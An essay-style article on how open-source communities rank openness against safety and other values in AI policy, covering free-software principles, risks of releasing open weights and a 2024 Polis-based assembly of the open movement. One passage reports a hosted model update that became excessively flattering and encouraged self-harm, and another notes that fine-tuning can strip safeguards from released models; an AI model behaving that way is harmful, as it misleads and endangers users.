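# Openness, Safety and Other Values in the AI Policies of Open-Source Communities

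## What openness requires, and what it means to rank it against other values

Openness is the principle that anyone may use, study, modify and share a work without asking permission. The open movement consists of the people and organisations that apply this principle to software, data, research, education and culture. Its best-known products include the Linux operating system and Wikipedia. Artificial intelligence (AI) has led many in the movement to ask whether other values should sometimes come first. These include safety, which here means preventing serious harm from the misuse or failure of an AI system, and accountability, which means that an identifiable person or body must answer for what a system or a contribution does. Several communities have deliberated, voted or written rules on the question, starting from commitments they had mostly worked out decades earlier for ordinary software.

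### The four freedoms and the non-discrimination clauses

The American programmer Richard Stallman has campaigned for free software since 1984, when he began the GNU Project to build an operating system that its users would control. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* counts a program as free if its users have four freedoms:

- freedom 0, to run the program as they wish, for any purpose;
- freedom 1, to study how it works and change it;
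- freedom 2, to redistribute copies;
- freedom 3, to distribute copies of their modified versions.

The numbering starts at zero because the project began with three freedoms and later added the freedom to run the program, which it judged more basic. "Free" refers to liberty, so a free program can cost money. Freedoms 1 and 3 require access to the source code, the form in which programmers write and edit a program.

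Several details of the free software definition matter for AI. Users need not tell the developer or anyone else what they use a program for, and they may change it privately without disclosing the change. The developer may not revoke the licence or add restrictions later unless the user has done something wrong. Making a program reject certain inputs does not make it nonfree, because freedoms 1 and 3 let users remove the restriction and distribute the modified version.

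In the late 1990s, some developers began calling much the same practice "open source" to make it more appealing to business. The rules for open source began as a policy of Debian, a volunteer project that assembles a Linux-based operating system. Bruce Perens, who then led Debian, proposed the guidelines in July 1997 and later edited them into the Open Source Definition. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, maintains that definition and approves licences that meet it. The definition forbids licences to discriminate against any person or group (clause 5) or to restrict use in any "specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research (clause 6).

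The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives practical reasons. Clause 5 keeps the pool of possible contributors as wide as possible, and clause 6 keeps commercial users in the community. Perens's *The Open Source Definition* (1999) gives more political reasons. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronic design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it, and the ban remained in every derived version after apartheid ended. Perens also argued that an abortion clinic and an anti-abortion group must have equal use of a program, since their quarrel belongs in Congress, and that criminal law already covers criminal uses.

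Stallman (2012), in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, considers a harder example, a licence that forbids torture. His first objection is that it would fail, because licences depend on the state for enforcement, and a state that tortures will ignore the licence or have the case dismissed. His second is that developers disagree about ethics, and if each added their own ban, an operating system built from hundreds of components would carry hundreds of bans. Nobody could rely on it for any task, and users would move to proprietary software. Finally, he argues that even if such bans worked, developers should not have the power to impose them, just as a pen maker should have no power over what people write, even if they write orders to torture a dissident. He concludes that "Freedom 0 must be complete".

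The argument about enforcement is weaker against a company that fears lawsuits than against a government, and the one about pens depends on how closely a given tool resembles a pen. All of these arguments concern only the terms on which people may use a work that somebody has already published. Neither Stallman nor the GNU Project says that anyone must publish. Stallman leaves developers free to decide which functions to write, and the GNU Project leaves them free to keep a modified program to themselves.

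### Closed, open-weight and Open Source AI

A developer creates a modern AI model by running training code over a large body of data. The code adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model produces useful output. The model's openness depends mainly on which of these components (data, code and weights) the developer releases, and on what terms.

Take a clinic that wants a model to summarise patients' letters, and suppose that the model keeps confusing the names of two drugs.

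| | Closed | Open-weight | Open Source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the clinic gets | Access over the internet | The weights | The weights, the training code, and the data or a detailed account of it |
| Where the letters go | To the provider | Nowhere, if the clinic runs the model itself | Nowhere, if the clinic runs the model itself |
| What it can do about the drug names | Report the fault and wait | Train the model further on corrected letters | Also look for the cause in the data and code, and rebuild the model without it |
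| If the supplier shuts down | The service ends | The clinic's copy still works | The clinic's copy still works |

The right-hand column follows version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition, which applies the freedoms to use, study, modify and share to AI. Developers must disclose enough about their data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". They may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. In *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), the organisation illustrates the benefit of this openness with Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise or forget them, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

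Releasing every component does not make a model fully open if its licence contains a use restriction, a term that forbids stated uses. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, places BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, one step short of fully open. Anyone can download BLOOM's weights, data and code, but the licence limits what they may do with them. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested its definition found that Olmo passed, Meta's Llama 2 failed, and BLOOM would probably pass if its legal terms changed. Clause 6 was written for software, but these assessments apply the same principle to AI models.

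### What release gives up, and what it gives

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists several controls available to a developer who keeps a model on its own servers. The developer can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model. None of these controls works on a copy that somebody has downloaded.

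A developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two releases by OpenAI. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, the company went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published. A website can delete its copy of the weights, which stops many casual users, but copies elsewhere still work.

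Safeguards are also hard to keep in place once a model is released openly. Some are separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs, which anyone running the model can switch off. Others come from training, and further training (fine-tuning) can undo them. Casper and colleagues think protective techniques can at best make this laborious. The publisher also cannot tell who is running the model or for what purpose, so it may never learn of a harmful use, let alone trace it.

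The GNU Project's detailed terms show that all of this is intentional. Free software promises permission that nobody can revoke, the right to alter a program, and the right to use it without reporting that use to anyone. Ordinary free programs have always had these properties, and the movement accepted the drawbacks.

Developers have less control over what an AI model can do than over what conventional software can do. Stallman could tell programmers who disliked a use not to write the feature, but a model picks up abilities in training that its developers did not write and may not have foreseen. The nearest substitute is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has markedly reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons in some experiments and done little in others.

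These losses have to be weighed against benefits that a closed model cannot fully match. Outsiders can check a developer's claims for themselves, and some research on how models work needs the weights. The clinic in the example avoids depending on a single supplier and keeps its patients' letters in the building. People who defend computer networks can also adapt an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. Some of the benefits of openness are therefore safety benefits, and a dispute that looks like openness against safety may be about two opposing effects on safety.

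The broadest benefit of openness is that it can spread power more widely. A 2024 essay published by Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that concentrated control is itself "a fundamental AI risk", though taxonomies of AI danger often omit it, and that open models reduce this risk by giving smaller firms, public bodies and speakers of neglected languages something to build on. The argument is good, but it needs two qualifications. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a free download helps a village school less than it helps a rival company. Openness can also increase the concentration of power it is meant to reduce, which Open Future, a European think tank that works with the movement, calls the "Paradox of Open". In an example from the Chatham House essay, companies use freely available knowledge and culture as raw material for commercial AI services and may give nothing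 back.

### Five ways to relate openness to another value

Agreeing that openness is not the only value settles little about what to do, because even someone who would choose openness in every conflict can agree that safety matters the rest of the time. The claim that safety is equally important is stronger, since it means openness does not automatically take priority. The claim that safety should take priority when the two conflict is stronger still, but it leaves open whether this applies always or only when enough is at stake. A community's position on one of these claims does not reveal its position on the others.

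An invented case helps separate the possible positions. A volunteer project has trained a model that plans how to make chemical compounds. About 2,000 schools and small laboratories that can't afford the commercial equivalent would use it. In tests, the model also produced a workable plan for making one banned poison. The plan adds little to what a trained chemist could find in a library, and governments control two of the ingredients. The project can publish the weights, host the model on its own servers with a filter and a check on who opens an account, or keep the model to itself.

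Strict priority means that the higher value wins every conflict, however small its stake. If openness ranks first, the volunteers publish, and they would still publish if the poison were new and easy to make. If safety ranks first, they publish nothing that adds any risk of serious harm, and they probably do not host the model either, because a determined person might get past the filter. The 2,000 laboratories would not change that decision. Few people apply either ranking to every case. Stallman comes close to giving openness strict priority, but only for licences.

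Weighing means deciding each conflict by how much of each value is at stake. The volunteers would compare the gain to the laboratories with the marginal risk, which is the harm that publication adds to what would have happened anyway. Here the gain is large and the added harm is small, so they publish. If the recipe were new, they would withhold it. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of weighing at each stage of a release. One weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, is that small additions of risk accumulate. If each of twenty releases raised the yearly chance of a mass poisoning by a tenth of a percentage point, each might look acceptable alone, but together they would add two percentage points.

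A limit keeps openness as the default but forbids it past a stated threshold of harm. Suppose the project has a rule against publishing any model that gives workable instructions for a banned weapon. Testing shows that the model gives a recipe for such a poison, so the weights stay private, however many laboratories would gain and however little the recipe adds. The volunteers may still host the model, because the rule does not forbid hosting. A limit differs from strict priority for safety in that the volunteers would have published the weights without further argument if testing had not turned up the poison.

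Limits are common in recent proposals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would bar open release only for its top tier of systems, and Tse and colleagues combine their weighing with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the European think tank CFG, ends with a blunter rule: "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all." If "safely" means free of all risk, this rule gives safety strict priority. But the report also asks for concrete, testable criteria, which makes the rule a limit, and the question becomes where the threshold should lie and who runs the tests.

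Equal standing gives neither value a built-in advantage. In *Next Wave Openness*, the lawyer Michael Weinberg (2021) described members of open communities who regard other values as "equally important to openness" and try to add them, hoping that the values do not fundamentally conflict. In the chemistry case they do conflict, and equal standing alone does not settle what to do. Two values can both matter greatly without any common measure that shows which matters more here, which philosophers call incommensurability (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Incommensurable Values*). The volunteers would need something else, such as a vote or a new option that gives up less of either value. For instance, they might retrain the model without the material on poisons and publish that version.

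The remaining position is that openness is only a means, and that a community should judge it by its effects. Paris and Rismani (2025) propose something close to this for AI in *When Openness Fails*. They say assessors should ask whether effects such as democratisation and autonomy really follow from a release, given who will reuse the system and under what conditions. If the volunteers wanted to get a planning tool to laboratories that cannot pay, hosting achieves this and nothing important is lost, but if they wanted to free those laboratories from dependence on any supplier, hosting fails because the project has become the supplier. The answer depends on which purpose the group names, and members may find, even after years of working together, that they had different ones in mind. Participants in the workshops behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) split along these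 lines. One group's proposals included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities."

### What a community can decide

Communities do not rank values in the abstract. They make particular decisions, and five kinds recur.

- A definition settles what may carry a name such as "open source". It stops nobody from publishing anything, but the name can have legal effects. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source AI from some obligations.
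- A licence sets the terms for everyone who receives a work, including people the author will never meet.
- A release decision settles whether a particular work goes out at all, and in what form.
- A rule for contributors governs what a project accepts from the people who work on it, for instance whether they may submit code that an AI system wrote.
- A position on law is an attempt to influence rules that bind everyone, members or not.

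A ranking of values that suits a licence may not suit a law, so a community can consistently put openness first when writing a licence and safety first when addressing a legislature. The founding documents already treat licences and laws differently. The GNU Project accepts that export controls bind people who distribute software, but holds that a free licence must not make obeying any substantial export rule a condition of the four freedoms. The OSI lets a licence warn users about such controls but not incorporate them. Perens and Stallman reason the same way about crime and torture, which they want the law or politics to deal with rather than licences.

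Rules for contributors barely affect the four freedoms. The GNU Project notes that freedom 3 gives people the right to distribute their own version of a program, but not to take part in someone else's project. A community can therefore reject AI-written code for the sake of accountability and still publish everything it makes as free software.

Some mistakes are also harder to reverse than others. A project can repeal a rule for contributors next year, and a standards body can revise a definition, as the OSI has done with its own, but a developer cannot recall published weights. This is a reason to ask for firmer limits on a release than on the other four. For the same reason, a vote to change a definition or a contributor rule is weak evidence of how the same people would vote on publishing a dangerous model.

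## The 2024 assembly that asked the open movement about values beyond openness

In February and March 2024, 265 people from across the open movement voted online on statements about how governments should regulate generative AI. Open Future ran the vote with Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes standard licences for sharing creative work, and Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group. Some of the statements were about openness itself. Hong and Tarkowski (2024), in *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons*, report that almost all participants thought openness was not the only value that mattered, and that 72% did not accept that every restriction on sharing goes against the spirit of openness. They call this "possibly the most interesting result of the assembly". How much it shows about choosing between openness and safety depends on what the statements said and who voted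 on them.

### From seven principles to an online vote

The assembly grew out of a workshop in Mexico City in October 2023, just before Creative Commons' global summit. About 30 activists and experts there drafted seven principles for regulating generative AI, which appear in Creative Commons' *Making AI Work for Creators and the Commons* (2023). The principles concerned the commons, the stock of works and data that anyone may use, such as Wikipedia, open-access research and openly licensed photographs. AI developers had trained their models on this material, and the drafters feared that most of the gains would go to a few companies in the United States and China. But they did not want copyright to restrict access to the commons. They accepted that creators might opt out of AI training but opposed requiring consent in advance, because copyright lasts so long and nobody actively manages most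 works.

The drafters had consulted Sean Flynn, who directs a research programme on copyright and the right to research. He noted that they did not claim the principles fully reflected the Creative Commons community, and he disagreed with some of the principles. For example, he doubted that closing off the commons would help poorer countries, since a programmer there needs free material more than a large company does.

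The online assembly was meant to test the principles on a wider group. An alignment assembly is a participatory process that gathers a group's views to inform AI policy. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* explains that the process was developed because a small share of the people affected by AI currently decide matters such as when to release a model and how much risk is acceptable. In 2023 the organisation ran assemblies with OpenAI, Anthropic, Taiwan's digital ministry and Creative Commons. The Creative Commons trial, held at the Mexico City summit, had 25 voters. Participants in the 2024 assembly never met, and voted on short statements whenever it suited them.

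### How Polis works

The organisers used Polis, an online tool in which participants vote on one another's short statements. The paper *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), co-written by the tool's developers, describes the method.

The organisers start with seed statements, which set the tone and give the first participants something to vote on. Open Future wrote 23, eight of them based on the seven principles. Participants can then add statements of up to 140 characters, but cannot reply to anyone else's. In this assembly, moderators checked each new statement before others saw it. They rejected 71 of the 188 submissions for being mistakes, spam, off topic or too similar to existing statements. The remaining 117 brought the total to 140.

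Participants see one statement at a time and choose Agree, Disagree or Pass/Unsure. Open Future's *FAQ* listed thirteen reasons for choosing the last option, including "I need more information", "I both agree and disagree" and "This isn't that important to me".

New participants answered the seed statements first. Polis normally picks later statements by a weighted lottery, in which the weight of a statement is

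[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−N/5))]²

Here *a* is the estimated share of voters who agree with the statement, *p* is the estimated share who pass, *E* measures how well the statement separates people with different views, and *N* is the number of votes so far. The final term favours new statements, but its effect shrinks as votes come in. The term *a* strongly favours popular statements. Polis estimates *a* as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2), so ten agreements in ten votes give 11/12, while ten disagreements give 1/12. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) calculates that, if the statements are otherwise alike, squaring gives the popular one 121 times the weight of the unpopular one.

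To find opinion groups, Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It codes agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike appear close together. Finally, it divides the map into two, three, four and five groups in turn and keeps the division whose groups are tightest and most clearly separated.

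Polis leaves out anyone who cast fewer than seven votes, because they would clump near the centre of the map. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold*, part of the tool's documentation, calls this cut-off a "magic number" that analysts can change.

Polis also scores how far agreement with a statement extends across the groups, by estimating the share of each group that agrees and multiplying those shares. For example, two statements might each have the support of 140 out of 200 people, who are split into groups of 150 and 50. A statement supported by 135 people in the large group and 5 in the small one scores about 0.10, while one supported by 105 and 35 scores about 0.48. A large group therefore cannot produce a high score alone, which is the main reason for using Polis rather than an ordinary poll.

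### Who took part, and how much they saw

The 265 participants cast 13,327 votes, or about 50 each, compared with a median of 32.5 votes per person in the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff analysed. But the average participant voted on only 36% of the 140 statements, and the average statement received about 95 votes.

Those votes were probably not spread evenly. The seed statements were available from the first day and came first in the queue. If all 265 people had voted on all 23 seeds, they would have cast 6,095 votes on them, leaving just over 60 for each statement that a participant wrote. Hong and Tarkowski also found that few people came back to vote on later additions. The percentages for participants' statements are therefore based on fewer people, and not always the same people.

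Creative Commons invited people to register their interest, so the participants selected themselves. Of the 231 who answered a background questionnaire, 107 were in Europe and 75 in North America, together 79%. Another 19 were in South and Central America, 13 in Africa, 13 in Asia and 4 in Oceania. The organisers had translated their material into Spanish and worked with Latin American groups, but they describe the response from the global majority as low.

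The questionnaire's respondents included 126 activists and experts, 68 creators and 37 stewards (people from organisations that look after shared collections). Open education was the largest field, with 54 people, while open culture and open software had 36 each. About 24% called themselves experts in AI, and another 71% said they understood it to some degree. Hong and Tarkowski warn against treating the results as demographically representative and present them as qualitative insights into views within the movement.

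### Support for the seven principles

Open Future shortened the principles to fit the format and split the last one in two. Some of the changes affected the meaning.

| Principle of 2023, in brief | Change in the 2024 statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People may study existing works to make new ones, including by machine | Does not mention machines | 95% |
| 2. Creators can express preferences about AI training, but the law should go no further than an opt-out | Drops the limit on what the law may require | 83% |
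| 3. Policy must address other rights, such as data protection, probably outside copyright | Drops the remark about copyright | 90% |
| 4. Traditional knowledge needs special attention, including ways for communities to authorise its use | Makes use for training subject to that authorisation | 61% |
| 5. The law must allow non-commercial training in the public interest | Drops the examples of research and education | 48% |
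| 6. AI developers should share their gains with contributors to the commons | Says "must" instead of "should" | 77% |
| 7a. Governments should invest in public computing | Little change | 88% |
| 7b. Governments should invest in training data held as a commons | Little change | 87% |

The 95% agreement with the first principle is weak evidence of support for AI training, because a person who opposed all AI training could still agree that people should be able to study existing works. The 83% for the second doesn't measure support for the opt-out compromise, because the statement left out the half of the principle that contained it.

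Fewer than half of the voters supported Principle 5, the one closest to a traditional demand of the movement, while 16% disagreed and 34% were unsure. Hong and Tarkowski call this "a major shift for open advocacy", since campaigners had long sought copyright exceptions for analysing text and data by computer. With so many voters unsure, "shift" is too strong a word. Some people may also have disliked the principle because it was too narrow. Flynn, who favours broad research rights, had warned that nobody has a good way to separate scientific from commercial use. But most of the doubt seems to have come from people who thought the principle too broad, since Hong and Tarkowski found it concentrated among the participants most critical of AI.

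### The two opinion groups

Polis sorted the 211 people who had cast at least seven votes into two groups. Hong and Tarkowski called the larger group, with 74% of these voters, the Interventionists. They thought generative AI exploits creators and the commons, and they favoured many kinds of regulation, including using copyright to address broader ethical concerns. The other 26%, the Regulatory Skeptics, were more hopeful about what AI could add to the commons and more inclined to see AI training as a normal use of shared work.

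The groups disagreed most about exploitation and copyright. Overall, 63% agreed that generative AI exploits creators and the commons for profit without permission, credit or compensation, but most Skeptics disagreed or were unsure. The Skeptics also firmly rejected using copyright to soften AI's effects on creators and workers. According to Hong and Tarkowski, they accepted that AI might require some restrictions on openness but thought copyright law was the wrong tool. Stallman and Perens similarly argued that law and politics, rather than licences, should deal with harmful uses.

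The organisers had expected activists, creators and stewards to divide, but the Skeptics' share was similar in all three groups (29%, 29% and 23%). The share varied more with expertise. About half of the self-described AI experts were Skeptics (Hong and Tarkowski give both 50% and 54%), compared with 20% of those who said they understood AI to some degree. Knowing more about AI might make people less worried about it, or people who like AI might be more likely to become experts.

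Skeptics made up 36% of respondents in open-source software and in the group covering galleries, libraries, archives and museums, the highest share of any field. The lowest was 17%, in open data. Nearly two-thirds of the software respondents were Interventionists, even though their tradition defends the freedom to run a program for any purpose. Regional differences were larger. Of the 55 respondents from the United States and Canada, 29 were Skeptics, while all 29 from the United Kingdom and Germany were Interventionists. Only 172 people were both assigned to a group and completed the questionnaire, and Hong and Tarkowski consider the national samples too small for firm conclusions.

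The two groups Polis found also don't show that the movement has exactly two camps. Polis tries only two to five groups, and it reported two in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a figure. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, and the Computational Democracy Project accepts that there is no one "right way" to detect opinion groups. The two groups are a useful summary of who voted alike, but Hong and Tarkowski add that Polis doesn't measure how far apart they are.

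### The votes on openness itself

Three results support the finding about values beyond openness, and they are not equally informative.

Almost everyone agreed with the seed statement "Openness is not the only value our community should care about." Open Future advised participants that the best consensus statements are surprising, and warned that one such as "I am a human" would win a majority but teach nobody anything. Agreement with the seed statement is not very surprising, and a participant could agree with it and still put openness first in every conflict.

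Hong and Tarkowski also report near-unanimous agreement that ethics in AI is "just as important as" openness, but no such statement appears in the list of 140 they published. The closest is a participant's statement that "Openess in AI systems should be aligned to ethical principles". Either the list omits a statement that participants voted on, or the report paraphrases this one. The evidence that participants considered the two values equally important is therefore weak, since a person can want open systems to be ethical without having any view on the values' relative importance.

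The most informative result is the response to the seed statement "Any restrictions to sharing, including ethical ones, are against the spirit of 'open'". Hong and Tarkowski write that 72% of respondents "do not agree". If this means that they voted Disagree, the result is hard to attribute to a habit of agreeing with every statement. Agreement is common on Polis. In Gelauff's sample, about 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement, and only 29% of the votes on seed statements were disagreements. A seed statement that 72% reject is unusual, and participants must have read it and objected.

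Hong and Tarkowski take the vote as a sign that AI is fundamentally shifting how the movement defines openness, though they acknowledge that many other factors contribute. The vote cannot establish that the definition changed, because nobody had put the same statement to similar people before, and many of them may have disagreed with it for years. Some Creative Commons licences already forbid commercial use, and some require adapted works to carry the same terms. Anyone who considers those licences part of the movement has accepted some restrictions on sharing for reasons unrelated to AI.

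The statement on traditional knowledge is a partial check because it described an actual restriction. It would let communities refuse the use of their knowledge for training AI, and 61% agreed. Among the Skeptics, more than 36% disagreed and 20% were unsure, so fewer than 44% agreed. A smaller share therefore supported this particular ethical restriction than the 72% who rejected a ban on all such restrictions. This would be expected if some people accept restrictions in principle but object to each example.

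### Why the votes do not rank safety above openness

The 72% rejected an absolute rule in favour of openness but did not choose among the alternatives. People who would weigh openness against other values, set a limit on it, or always put safety first could all reject the statement about restrictions and agree that openness is not the only value. So could someone who would publish every model but keep patients' medical records private. These people would vote the same way in the assembly but disagree about whether to release the hypothetical chemistry model.

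The subject of the assembly also limits what the votes show about safety. The organisers asked about the commons mainly as material for training AI, and most of the participants' ethical concerns were about creators' pay, consent, traditional knowledge and the power of large companies. In that setting, a restriction on sharing more readily suggests keeping a photograph archive away from an AI company than withholding the weights of a dangerous model. People could support restricting the archive to protect photographers and still want every model to be open, perhaps because they distrust the same companies.

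A few of the 140 statements dealt with harmful uses. Participants proposed that nobody should use AI for military purposes and that AI should not generate fake photographs of real people. One wrote in German that AI would contribute massively to the destruction of society and that governments should ban or strictly regulate it. Others called for an agreed way to identify the person legally responsible for a system's output. But none of the statements mentioned biological or chemical weapons or addressed whether a developer should ever withhold a model's weights, and the word "safety" does not appear in the list. These omissions may reflect the organisers' choices as much as the participants' priorities, since the seed statements set the subject and the moderators removed anything outside it.

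Agree-or-disagree voting lets participants avoid conflicts between values. A participant can agree both that openness matters and that ethics matters without considering a case where one has to give way. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis is not well suited to ranking or prioritising. They recommend another tool, All Our Ideas, in which people repeatedly choose between two options. They also planned to let Polis users mark a statement as important to them, because a vote cast with strong conviction currently counts the same as a casual one.

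Other exercises have added a ranking. The Collective Intelligence Project's assembly with OpenAI produced a list of AI risks in order of public concern. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process in which Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders rated their agreement with each joint statement and then ranked the statements, since points of common ground may not be equally important. Debian's developers use ranked ballots for formal decisions. However, even a general ranking of values would not settle how much risk should stop a useful release.

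The simplest remedy would have been to include a statement that named a tradeoff, such as "Weights of a model that can explain how to make a banned weapon should stay private, even if small labs lose access." This fits within 140 characters, and votes on it would have shown whether participants accepted that limit on openness. Some people would have passed because their answer depended on the weapon or the labs, but that would have been useful to know too.

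A later assembly included a statement of this kind. In 2025 Europeana, which provides online access to Europe's cultural collections, consulted heritage professionals using the 2024 exercise as a model and with advice from Tarkowski. *Alignment paper on AI and the data space for cultural heritage* (O'Hare, Bočytė and colleagues, 2025) reports 10,242 votes from 372 people on 54 statements. Eighty-three percent agreed that companies were harvesting heritage data in the name of openness, often without consent or payment, and that the sector needed clearer boundaries. Agreement was still quite high that institutions should keep their data as open as possible even if other people profited from it through their AI models, but there was significant disagreement. Most of the larger group, which welcomed AI, wanted to keep the data open, while the more critical group was divided.

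The Europeana votes show that people's general concern about AI is a poor guide to how they would choose between values. Many people wanted clearer boundaries, but a good number of them must also have been willing to accept commercial profit for the sake of openness. However, the downside in that statement was unfair gain, so the result is weak evidence of what the same people would choose if the downside were a danger to life.

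### The case for the method, and the missing deliberation

Hong and Tarkowski make a reasonable case for running the assembly as they did. It was quick, people in more than 40 countries could take part without travelling, and participants could raise matters the organisers had overlooked. A fixed questionnaire would not have produced 117 additional statements. The grouping also revealed a disagreement about copyright that cut across occupations, which the organisers had not predicted. Hong and Tarkowski describe Polis as a way to discover possibilities in a complicated dispute, not necessarily one for making decisions.

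Small and colleagues describe what such a process achieved in Taiwan, where nearly 2,000 people used Polis in 2015 to discuss Uber. They split into supporters and opponents, but both groups wanted fair regulation and liability insurance for drivers. An ordinary vote for or against Uber would not have shown this agreement. The organisers, from the vTaiwan programme, followed the Polis stage with face-to-face discussion, and the process could lead to a law. The Europeana consultation has also led to further work, including Europeana's *The case for Public AI* (2026), a position paper for the heritage sector.

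Hong and Tarkowski acknowledge that their exercise had a low response from much of the world, gaps in the data and few returning participants. They also stress that Polis records votes without reasons. Experts who helped interpret the results wanted to know why people had voted as they did, and what experience lay behind their statements. This information is essential for understanding the vote on restrictions, because people could have cast the same vote with traditional knowledge or bioweapons in mind and meant quite different things by it.

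One participant made a similar criticism during the assembly, in a statement for others to vote on. The participant called Polis a good start but added that "we need actual deliberation to collectively answer the complex questions" under discussion. In deliberation, people hear objections to their views, answer them and sometimes change their minds. Participants could read each other's statements and watch the groups form, but could not ask questions or reply to arguments.

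Before the voting began, Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, had raised a different doubt in *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* (2024), a post on his website. He called the approach fascinating and said he had signed up, but he feared that bypassing a truly democratic process would give commercial interests too much influence. He also thought it "too high-handed and undemocratic" to rely on principles drafted at a summit, even if everyone else might vote on them later.

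The results give little support to the worry about commercial influence, since three-quarters of the grouped participants were in the group most critical of AI companies. Downes was right about the principles, though. Participants could vote on shortened versions and add their own statements, but they could not amend the text. Open Future had promised to propose a refined set at the end, and the votes showed weak support for two principles. In their June 2024 report, Hong and Tarkowski suggest that those two may need revision, but they reprint the original seven without offering new wording.

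A later vTaiwan exercise on AI regulation combined online voting with discussion. According to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), 104 people voted on Polis in December 2024, and 44 then attended a workshop in Taipei. The two groups only partly overlapped. At the workshop, people voted on the most divisive statements, discussed them and voted again on a five-point scale. An assembly on openness could use the same sequence, asking participants to consider the benefits and dangers of a particular model and explain their votes.

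## How Creative Commons changed its account of openness

In 2019, news broke that IBM had assembled a dataset for training facial recognition systems, largely from photographs that people had shared on Flickr under Creative Commons licences. Creative Commons responded that copyright was not a good tool for protecting privacy or regulating surveillance. Anna Tumadóttir, its chief executive, recounts the episode in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026) and still agrees with that response. By late 2026, however, the organisation was drafting a contract for cases where copyright does not work, which would put conditions on AI developers' access to openly shared collections. It was also calling for a new definition of "open".

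### The vote at the 2023 summit

At the Mexico City summit in October 2023, 25 people used Polis to vote on how Creative Commons should respond when developers train AI on works under its licences. They cast 604 votes on 33 statements, according to Creative Commons' *What does the CC Community Think about Regulating Generative AI?* (2024).

Everyone rejected the statement "CC should not engage with AI or AI policy." They agreed that the organisation should act, but not necessarily on what it should do, since people who wanted to defend AI training and people who wanted to stop it could both reject the statement. Voters split into three groups over the proposed interventions.

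| Group | Share of voters | Supported | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moat Protectors, who wanted Creative Commons to keep to its existing expertise | 16% | Preference signals, some advocacy, non-commercial AI training in the public interest | Licences for AI models, political lobbying in the United States |
| AI Oversight Maximalists | 36% | Preference signals, model licences, attribution laws, teaching resources, lobbying, new regulators | None reported |
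| Equitable Benefit Seekers | 32% | Required authorisation for training on traditional knowledge, choice over where works are used, a share of profits made from the commons | Political lobbying in the United States |

The percentages correspond to four, nine and eight people, which leaves four in no group. Two groups backed preference signals, which are machine-readable statements of how creators want AI developers to treat their work, and the signals also fitted the third group's wish for choice. The largest group supported lobbying in the United States, but the other two, which together had more members, opposed it.

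Creative Commons acknowledged that the sample probably overrepresented Americans and Europeans and was too small to give a complete picture of what the community wanted. The Creative Commons Slack workspace alone had more than 22,000 members.

### How CC signals work

A Creative Commons licence gives permission that people would otherwise have to ask for, on conditions such as naming the author. Where the law already lets a developer train on a work without permission, the developer does not need the licence and can ignore its conditions. Creative Commons' *Position Paper on Preference Signals* (2024) concluded from community consultations that the organisation needed new tools alongside the licences. In June 2025 the organisation presented a draft of these tools, called CC signals. They were for people who wanted to keep sharing "with some terms attached" (*Why CC Signals*, 2025), including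 in places where copyright law is unclear or does not apply.

The steward of a large collection could choose one of four signals:

- Credit asks the developer to acknowledge the source, at a minimum by citing the dataset.
- Credit + Direct Contribution also asks for money or help in kind for the steward, in proportion to the developer's use and means.
- Credit + Ecosystem Contribution asks for similar support for the wider commons.
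- Credit + Open asks that the AI system itself be open, for instance by meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

To apply the first of these, an archive would add a line to robots.txt, the file in which websites give instructions to automated visitors. Creative Commons' *cc-signals* (2025), the project's technical documentation, has this example:

`Content-Usage: ai-use=n;exceptions=cc-cr`

The first term names a category of use, "n" means that the use is refused, and the exception allows it in return for credit. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical rules for the internet, is drafting the standard that the categories come from. An archive that wants to refuse AI use altogether can leave out the exception and needs no CC signal.

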